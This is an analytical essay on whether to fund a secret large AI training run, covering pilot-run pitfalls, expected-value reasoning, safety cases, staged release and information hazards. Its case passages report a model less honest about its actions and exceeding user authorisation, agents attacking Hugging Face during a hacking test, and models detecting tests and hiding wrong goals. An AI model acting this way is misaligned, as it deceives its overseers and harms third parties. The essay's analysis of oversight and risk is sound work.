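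A hidden fault can distort even a careful comparison, as it did when the optimizer Sophia was compared with AdamW. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would be with shuffled data. With the data shuffled, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

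The remaining speed-ups shrank as the models grew. Muon and SOAP, two of the best optimizers, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Measuring speed by the amount of data used also ignores differences in computation and memory. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) notes that Muon needs more computation per step than AdamW, and that SOAP needs much more memory. Wen and colleagues put Muon's extra computation below 10 per cent in a good implementation, but even that could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. They predicted from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though they did not train a model of that size.

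*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes the decline. It reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers adjust the settings correctly as the model grows. Without the right adjustment, the speed-up was inconsistent. Wen and colleagues had to predict their settings for the largest models and confirmed the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so imperfect settings for Muon might explain part of the decline they saw. A full search for both optimizers at the larger size would best settle this, but it would take a lot of compute.

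Conditions that seem minor can even change which method works better. Wen and colleagues found Muon better than an optimizer called Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, which was at least four times as large in their experiments. The funder should therefore ask for a pilot that resembles the planned full run in details like batch size. It should also ask how the team will choose settings for the full run, because nobody can afford to tune a $500 million run by trial and error.

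### When a small test favours the wrong method

A pilot can mislead even if the testers do everything correctly. In this invented example, C is the amount of computation in a training run, measured in multiples of the pilot, so the pilot has C = 1. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls as C grows. It is 2 × C^−0.10 for the old method and 1.9 × C^−0.09 for the new one. The new method has a lower loss in the pilot but improves more slowly as C grows.

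| Computation (C) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Speed-up from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pilot) | 2.000 | 1.900 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.589 | 1.544 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.262 | 1.255 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.020 | 0.84 |

The last column gives the computation the old method would need to match the new one, divided by what the new one used. In the pilot the new method looks much better, since the old one would need 67 per cent more computation to match it. The curves cross at about C = 169, where C^0.01 = 2/1.9. At C = 1,000 the old method could match the new one with 16 per cent less computation, so a funder who relied on the pilot would have paid extra for a worse model.

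A second run at C = 10 would show the speed-up falling from 1.67 to 1.33, which is a warning, but it would not locate the crossing point reliably. If the new method's exponent were −0.095 instead of −0.09, the curves would cross at about C = 28,500, and the new method would still be ahead at C = 1,000. At C = 10, the reducible losses for these two exponents differ by only about 1 per cent, so a small measurement error could reverse the decision.

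Oreskes and colleagues describe the same danger in geology, where errors too small to affect a model's fit to past data become serious when modellers forecast over much longer periods. To guard against this, testers should run both methods several times at each of several sizes, spread as widely as the budget allows. They should then report a range of forecasts instead of a single curve. It also helps to predict the largest pilot's result from the smaller ones before running it, since a forecast that fails there is unlikely to hold for the full run.

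### Predicting abilities from small runs

The funder cares more about what the finished model can do than about its loss, which is an imperfect guide to its abilities. Wen and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. In models of up to 520 million parameters, lower loss correlated closely with higher accuracy.

At 1.2 billion parameters, lower loss no longer led to better scores. Muon and Nesterov AdamW both reached lower loss than AdamW, but they averaged 66.98 and 66.70 per cent over ten tests, against 67.15 for AdamW. These differences are too small to show that AdamW was better, and most of Nesterov AdamW's deficit came from a single test, on which it scored 81 per cent and AdamW 85. The results show that a real but modest reduction in loss can make no visible difference to what a model can do.

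An ability that almost never appears in a pilot can also be common in a larger model, because steady improvement on the steps of a task can produce a late, rapid rise in how often the model completes it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it completes the task 12 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent 82 per cent.

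Testers can partly avoid this problem by scoring the steps separately, because those scores change more gradually. But they have to know what the steps are, and a larger model may solve the task in some other way. Abilities also depend on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A good series of pilot runs can therefore support a cautious forecast of loss, but a forecast of abilities from the same runs deserves less confidence.

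This matters most for abilities nobody wants the model to have. If breaking into a computer network takes 20 correct steps, a pilot that fails every attempt may still be close to a model that often succeeds. Testers should look for progress on the separate steps and treat it as a warning, even if the pilot never completes the task.

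## Deciding whether to build at full scale

The five researchers may object that pilot runs would waste time, and may ask again for the $500 million at once. Testing first is the right choice if three premises hold: a full-scale run is expensive or hard to reverse, cheaper tests can distinguish good theories from bad ones, and waiting for the tests does less damage than building on a false theory. Each premise has exceptions.

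### Objections to testing first

A developer can stop a training run partway and sometimes reuse the result. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company still hoped to train the same base model further, so some of the money was not wasted. Harm to outsiders is harder to undo and can happen before any release, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

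Small tests are least able to tell good theories from bad when the effects appear only at scale. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged over a fivefold increase in computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that he expected "further transformative capabilities" at the next level of progress but did not know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A pilot a thousandth the size of the full run could miss such effects. This is also a reason for caution about the full run, because if no small test can show what the finished model will do, the funder has to rely on the team's claims.

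Rivals may not wait while the funder runs tests. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Delay does the most harm when the theory is probably right and a rival is close behind. But the five researchers say the theory is a secret, and the surer they are that nobody else will find it soon, the less reason they have to hurry.

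Another objection is that methods in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, have often worked before anyone could explain them. A funder who insisted on a complete explanation first would have missed much of modern AI. Florida's attorney general cited this lack of understanding when he asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development, arguing that OpenAI admits it provides the service "without fully knowing how it works".

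Testing a system first doesn't require an explanation of why it works. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did well on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles even though its developers were largely wrong about why it worked. A funder could still have relied on that score for similar puzzles. An explanation matters more for safety, because a test covers only the conditions the testers tried. To expect the same good behaviour from a larger model in a new situation, the funder needs some reason to think whatever produced it will still be there.

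### When a pilot is worth its cost

In this invented example, building at full scale costs 100 and returns 300 if the theory is right, or nothing if it is wrong. A pilot costs 2 and passes 90 per cent of true theories and 10 per cent of false ones. The funder builds only if the theory passes.

Suppose the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Building at once costs 100 and returns 30 on average, for an average loss of 70. Now suppose 100 such theories, 10 of them true, go through the pilot first. Nine true theories and nine false ones pass. The 100 pilots cost 200, and building all 18 theories that pass costs 1,800 and returns 2,700. Piloting first therefore makes a profit of 700, or 7 per theory.

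Now suppose the theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true and a true theory returns 1,000. Building at once is worth 600 − 100 = 500. Out of 100 such theories, the pilot passes 54 true ones and four false ones, which gives a profit of 54,000 − 5,800 − 200 = 48,000, or 480 per theory. This is less than building at once because, although the pilot saves the cost of building 36 false theories, it also rejects six true ones, each of which would have made a profit of 900.

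In this second case, even a theory that failed the pilot would be worth building. Six of the 42 theories that fail are true, about 14 per cent, so the average return is 143 for a cost of 100. A funder who understood this would build regardless of the pilot's result, and so should not pay for the pilot. A more accurate pilot could still be worthwhile. One that never made a mistake would raise the value of piloting first to 538.

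The table gives the best choice for other starting probabilities, using the original pilot.

| Return if the theory is right | Do nothing | Pilot first | Build at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 6% | 6% to 80% | Above 80% |
| 1,000 | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 49% | Above 49% |

With the same figures, the objections can make a pilot not worth running. Suppose the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a return of 300 if it is, but its main effect appears only at scale, so the pilot passes just half of true theories. Piloting first is then worth −1 and building at once is still worth −70, so the funder should do neither.

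A race with a rival can justify skipping the pilot for a theory that is probably right, but it seldom justifies building on one that is probably wrong. If the delay helps the rival, piloting first remains profitable until the return falls from 300 to about 222. Beating the rival might be worth more than the product itself, but even if that raised the return to 1,000, building at once would only break even, while piloting first would be worth 70 if the delay didn't reduce the return.

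### When other people bear the loss

A safety claim needs a different calculation, because the possible loss can far exceed the cost of the run. Let *G* be the net gain if the system is safe, *H* the net harm if it isn't, and *p* the probability that it is safe. Building is worthwhile only if *p* × *G* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* must exceed *H*/(*G* + *H*). If *G* is 300 and *H* is 2,700, the threshold is 2,700/3,000, or 90 per cent.

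The funder may have a much lower threshold. If they would lose only the 100 they invested, they would expect to profit once the chance of safety exceeds 100/400, or 25 per cent. Between 25 and 90 per cent, the funder would therefore expect to profit from a run that is a bad bet for everyone combined.

Making the builder pay for the harm narrows this gap, but only up to what the builder owns. A funder with assets of 500 can lose no more than 500, so their threshold rises only to 62.5 per cent. In OpenAI's case, thezvi would accept some expected harm during training if the company could easily pay for it and did, but regards unbounded harm as a very different matter. Insurance could cover some harms beyond the builder's means, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most of them.

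A safety test has to be very good for a pass to raise the probability of safety to a high threshold. Say the funder is 80 per cent sure the system is safe, and the test passes 95 per cent of safe systems. If it also passes 30 per cent of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability of safety to about 93 per cent, which is enough. If it passes half of the unsafe ones, the probability reaches only 88 per cent. Pachocki expects models to become better at detecting when developers are testing them, and an unsafe model that detects a test will pass more often.

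These figures are also less certain than those for the pilot. We have some idea from experience of what a training run costs, but people who disagree about AI may choose very different values for *H*. If the harm were 100 times larger, the threshold would be 99.9 per cent, and no current test could justify that much confidence.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013, the European Commission funded an ambitious scientific claim at large scale when it launched the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, repeated his 2009 forecast that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes a simulation with tens of billions of neurons as the project's central aim, and puts the planned funding at €1.19 billion over ten years. The original proposal also included computing tools for neuroscientists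 everywhere.

On 7 July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, in which they complained of an "overly narrow approach" that risked missing the project's goals. Many laboratories had refused to join from the start, and in June the project's leaders had proposed removing a neuroscience subproject, along with 18 more laboratories.

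The signatories wanted a transparent review of the science and the management before the Commission renewed the funding. The core project was to receive about €50 million a year. Partner projects were to receive another €50 million a year, mostly from member states. If the review could not meet their conditions, the signatories wanted the money to go to individual researchers instead. They threatened to boycott the partner projects, and by 24 July more than 700 scientists and students had backed the protest, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014).

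They argued partly for testing first. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported that they thought scientists needed to do more basic research before they could usefully model the brain on a computer. Building a bigger computer would not provide the measurements that scientists still had to make.

The project's members replied that the letter had "saddened" them because it divided the effort to understand the brain. New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* reports that they acknowledged the critics' concerns and invited them to a scientific discussion. The Commission defended the project's right to set its own research scope but agreed to look at how the project was managed. Robert Madelin, the official responsible, was "pretty confident" that the parties could resolve many of the concerns within a couple of months, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Madelin responds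 to Human Brain Project criticism* (2014). Markram defended the project by arguing that new directions in science naturally cause controversy.

The mediation took longer than Madelin expected, and its 27-member committee reported the following March. It recommended, among other things, setting concrete goals achievable in the time available, concentrating on fewer activities and bringing back research on cognition. The project adopted the recommendations in full, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). Its board had already voted in February 2015 to replace the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with a larger board.

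The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It did produce an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a map of one part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. A trial with 356 patients in French hospitals began testing whether personalised brain models could improve epilepsy surgery. The project also built EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share brain data and run simulations.

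Pipa and colleagues call these results impressive and transformative, and report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, especially those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. Such targets measure how useful the platform was, and are weak evidence of whether Markram's claim was sound. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* quotes project member Yves Frégnac, who saw only "bits of the brain" in its output. The theorist Fred Wolf, who had signed the letter and left the project, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work.

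The money came in four phases, and laboratories competed for it in each one. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The Human Brain Project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) confirms that the total includes contributions from partners. Paying in phases allowed the Commission to change course after the protest, before it had spent everything on the original plan.

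But building in phases tests a claim only if somebody decides beforehand which result would count against it. In the *Nature* article that *Scientific American* reprinted, David Hansel, a neuroscientist who also signed the letter, said the project lacked a list of "top and reasonable questions to address". An early phase might have tested whether a simulation of a small piece of brain tissue could predict something its builders had not already measured.

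The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubted that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the Commission's way of choosing projects encouraged the exaggeration, and without that exaggeration the useful atlas and platform might not exist. Nobody knows whether individual grants would have produced more for the same money. But the critics were right about the simulation, and the Commission could have taken their advice before it launched the project.

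### Waiting for scientific consensus

Some people want a much stricter rule for AI. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

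In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that 64 per cent of respondents to the organisers' poll agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. An organisation that campaigns for a ban commissioned the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Requiring consensus would prevent one optimistic laboratory from deciding that its system was safe enough, and requiring public support would give a say to the people who would bear most of the harm. The five researchers would have to satisfy both conditions if their theory led to superintelligence, and they could hardly do so without showing anyone the method.

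The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or what evidence should persuade them. Scientists might reach a consensus based on theory and experiments with weaker systems, but someone who thinks the important effects appear only at scale will doubt that such evidence could ever be enough. For that person, the conditions amount to a permanent ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

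### Safety cases before training

OpenAI proposed a less demanding condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them.

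Their definition concerns deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using safety cases for decisions about development, including training. A case for training is harder to make because the finished system doesn't exist yet. The developer can use evidence from smaller models to argue that the system will probably behave well, and point to its own security measures to argue that the system could do little damage if it didn't. Since the first argument depends on extrapolation, the case may have to rely more on the second.

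OpenAI's guidelines cover both, along with live monitoring of the model. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

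Giving each reviewer a veto is a sensible protection, because the run goes ahead only if the most cautious reviewer agrees. But the reviewers all work for a company that gains from the run, and a head of safety who vetoes too often may lose the job. OpenAI's guidelines would also give auditors enough access to check the case, which helps if the auditors are independent and can report what they find.

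OpenAI admits it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, since a new system may fail in a way nobody listed. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because the attempt is evidence about how the next, more capable model may behave.

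A month earlier, in August, the company had similarly held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring increased the computation needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release.

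### Learning safety by building in steps

Others think developers can learn to make AI safe only by building it in steps, because a weaker system won't show all the problems of a stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is close to this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. He considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to slow down.

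Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes that a new frontier model should wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that he also wants a law barring companies from training more capable systems until they meet matching safety standards. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own progress on safety or security by January.

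David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, thinks fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants laboratories to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

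The Hugging Face attack supports both sides to some extent. OpenAI learned from it not to rely on isolated test environments alone, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. But another company was harmed in the process. Building in steps is a reasonable way to learn if each failure is small enough to survive and the people who might be hurt have some protection. Amodei's argument that careful builders can keep the risk small does not show that a particular run meets either condition.

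Developers also need a way to decide when one step ends. Pachocki proposed limits that no company would cross until researchers had made a specified improvement in monitoring AI. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, with lower scores for better models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them appear closer to any fixed limit. Measuring prediction per character would largely remove this distortion, but perplexity would still measure a model's abilities only indirectly.

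Smaller steps make surprises less likely but cost more. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* suggests that the risk could change over a threefold increase in computation, or even less. If the funder tripled the computation each time and cost rose in proportion, the smaller runs would together add about $250 million to the $500 million cost of the final run. Tenfold steps would add only about $55 million. The smaller runs give the funder a chance to stop before the most expensive and dangerous one, but only if the funder and the team agree beforehand which results would end the project, and somebody outside the team can enforce the agreement.

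## Deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish

The five researchers may be right about their theory but wrong about the danger of publishing it. The danger they fear would be an information hazard, a term that *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) limits to harm from true information. A false safety claim can also do harm if another laboratory relies on it, but the remedy is to expose the error, which requires more openness.

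Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguishes several forms of the hazard. The most obvious is usable data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. For an AI theory, this would be the training code or a finished model's weights. A general idea can also be dangerous if people who hear it can work out the details, as physicists could once they had thought of using nuclear fission in a bomb. Finally, drawing attention to something already public can add to the risk. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which would work best, so a defender who explains which weakness is most worrying helps the attacker choose.

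Secrecy can attract attention too, as in the story of the Soviet copy of the Space Shuttle. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The five researchers run the same risk whenever they tell someone that their method is too dangerous to describe.

### Questions to answer before publishing

A researcher with a worrying result should ask who could use it for harm, what those people still lack, who could use it for defence, how soon others will find it, and what is lost if it is wrong and nobody can check. It helps to answer these questions in order, because an early answer can settle whether to publish. If nobody could use the result for harm, the researcher doesn't need to estimate how soon others will find it.

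Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a model that covers most of this decision. They compare how much a publication would add to attackers' abilities with how much it would add to defenders'. Attackers gain only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it.

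| Possible attackers | Number | Chance each can use the method if it stays secret | Chance if the team publishes a paper | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Skilled criminal groups | 50 | 2% | 40% | 19 |
| State agencies | 5 | 90% | 100% | 0.5 |

Here publication mainly helps the criminal groups. If the team also released a program that anyone could run, the amateurs' chance might rise to 5 per cent, which would add 50 users instead of one. The table shows the number of users, not how much damage each could do, and one state agency could do more harm than all the amateurs together.

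What a team can safely release therefore depends partly on what attackers lack. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a scientific insight helps highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, while code helps less capable groups and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A team worried about amateurs might publish the paper and withhold the weights, but that would do little to stop a rival government.

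If the method becomes dangerous only after a $500 million training run, few criminals could use it, and publication would mostly help large companies and governments. If a version the five researchers can afford to train is already dangerous, they should be able to show a trusted assessor what it can do.

After defenders learn about a threat, somebody still has to find a solution, and the people at risk have to adopt it. Publication helps most when it brings in many new people to work on a problem that they can solve with few resources, and least when the defenders already know about the threat or have no good response.

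Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to withhold a result should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and should disregard the chance that another group will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise every group can justify publishing by pointing to the others, as researchers often do. That is a good rule for a profession, but a single team still needs to know how long withholding would keep the result from becoming public. If a rival is six months behind and likely to publish, withholding gains six months at most, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

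Shevlane and Dafoe intentionally leave out the non-security benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, and concentrate on deliberate misuse. For the funder, an undetected mistake may matter more. The team could waste $500 million on a false theory or, worse, build an unsafe system because nobody outside had the chance to find the flaw in its safety argument. Avoiding criticism therefore does more harm when the team plans to do more with the result.

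### Why software bugs are a poor guide

AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security. People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first and tell the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this often makes everyone safer. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

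In other fields, disclosure can help attackers more. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design in the 1960s would have been worse, because it would have helped countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone build better shelters.

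Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are closer to these cases, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real ones.

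Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Grover, a model from the University of Washington, could write fake news and detect it. Its developers used the detector to filter out the articles it flagged as fake. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They don't estimate the fraction, and their examples are mostly about fake text and speech. The comparison with software works better for AI that finds software bugs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos only to a small group of partners, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that restricting it to security researchers sounded necessary. A head start helps here because defenders can fix the bugs they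 find.

### GPT-2 as a test case

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. It also said it was not sure it had made the right decision. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences.

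People could already write all these things by hand, so the dispute was about scale. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* warned of astroturfing, or faking public support. Companies and governments already did this, but a language model could make it cheaper. On the other side, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the harm.

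OpenAI then released the model in stages, from smaller to larger versions, and studied the effects in between. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model in November. This approach needs good security. When Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

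By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs to show that a malicious person could easily reproduce the model too.

Meanwhile, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed no sign of writing code to do it and seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers blamed press coverage of the announcement for this interest, so OpenAI's warning had apparently created a small attention hazard. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are harder to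 observe.

Tests of GPT-2 gave OpenAI reasons for and against releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

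OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but said this was too inaccurate to use alone. To see why, suppose 1 per cent of a million posts are written by a machine, and the detector is right about 95 per cent of both human and machine posts. It will flag 9,500 machine posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts will be human. If it were right 99.9 per cent of the time, about one in eleven flagged posts would be human.

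By November other organisations had released larger language models, so keeping GPT-2 back could no longer prevent much. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have an example of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked for GPT-2, because motivated people could reproduce it. They recommended better methods for weighing the risks of publication, ways for outside researchers to help assess those risks, and more communication between laboratories. Before the announcement, OpenAI had not known how soon others would build something similar, which it needed to know to judge what a delay would achieve.

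The lack of visible misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. OpenAI saw no large-scale abuse of the 774-million-parameter version, which was public for about three months and wrote almost as convincingly as the full model. The company seems to have overestimated the immediate danger, though the nine-month delay did fairly little harm.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, adds that by then anyone could train a model similar to GPT-2 for about $20. Clark, quoted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, proposes having more people, including some linked to governments, track what AI systems can do. The five researchers have also made a forecast about danger, and so far nobody else can check it.

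### Disclosing the capability but not the method

A team can announce what a system does without explaining how to build it. This warns the people who need to prepare and gives less help to anyone who wants to copy the system.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's code and data, but what it published gave a competent team with enough computing power most of what it needed to reproduce the model. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data. It also explained that it had chosen the text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had approved of.

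Even an announcement without details can help a rival. Bostrom notes that proof that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it. Suppose copying a method would cost a rival $100 million and earn it $1 billion if the method works. If the rival gives the method a 5 per cent chance, it expects to lose $50 million and won't try. Once it knows the method works, it expects to gain $900 million. A rival that already thought the chance was 50 per cent would have started without the announcement. The announcement therefore helps rivals most when the result is surprising, which is also when the public most needs a warning.

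Even a little information can prompt others to pursue a result. An exaggerated rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), fears that such episodes will discourage people from sharing promising lines of research.

### The case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the companies closest to AGI should disclose far more. He used AGI to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

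His safety argument begins with how little AI developers understand their systems. SpaceX designs its rockets using known physical laws and detailed simulations, but new ones still blow up, and the engineers find the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a system will acquire in training, and no reliable way to measure those goals afterwards. A system with the wrong goals might also try to stop people from noticing. If a company works in secret, only a handful of people can look for such faults, and only its leaders and a few officials will read their reports.

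The second argument is about power. The same small group could decide what the system is for, and outsiders would find out too late to object.

Kokotajlo's proposals would let companies keep their code and weights secret. But he wants them to publish their safety cases and measurements of what their internal models can do, and to let employees describe how the company uses those models. He also suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access.

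One critic objected that the information would help competitors see which research to pursue, raise money, and train their own models on the leading model's outputs. Kokotajlo had once worried that announcing milestones would speed up the race, but came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He expected China to learn much of the information by spying, and pointed out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

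That answer is more convincing for foreign governments than for rival American companies, which probably spy less. Another participant argued that the rule should be judged as a rule for every company. On that view, protecting the leading company's lead does little for anyone else unless the company would use the extra time to work on safety.

Others doubted that disclosure would spread power. In response to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, they argued that a government told about AGI might take control of it, and that no reliable process exists for turning a whole population's wishes into goals for a machine. These problems are serious, but the public can't begin to solve them if it doesn't know the system exists.

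### The case for keeping even safety ideas private

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view. Leake argues that many more people, with much more money, are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, and that alignment is harder. Leake also thinks research rarely helps alignment without helping capabilities too. For example, a better way to see what happens inside a model might also help its developers make it more powerful. Leake therefore wants researchers to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and expects the answer will usually be no.

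Leake applies this to small contributions and to ideas that are already public, because repeating a public idea draws more attention to it. Leake prefers private discussion among trusted alignment researchers, but admits there was no good system for this and advises people without one to keep their ideas to themselves.

One reply is a simple calculation. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would go at most about 10 per cent faster. If ending publication made safety work 50 per cent less productive, secrecy would slow safety work far more than it could slow capabilities work.

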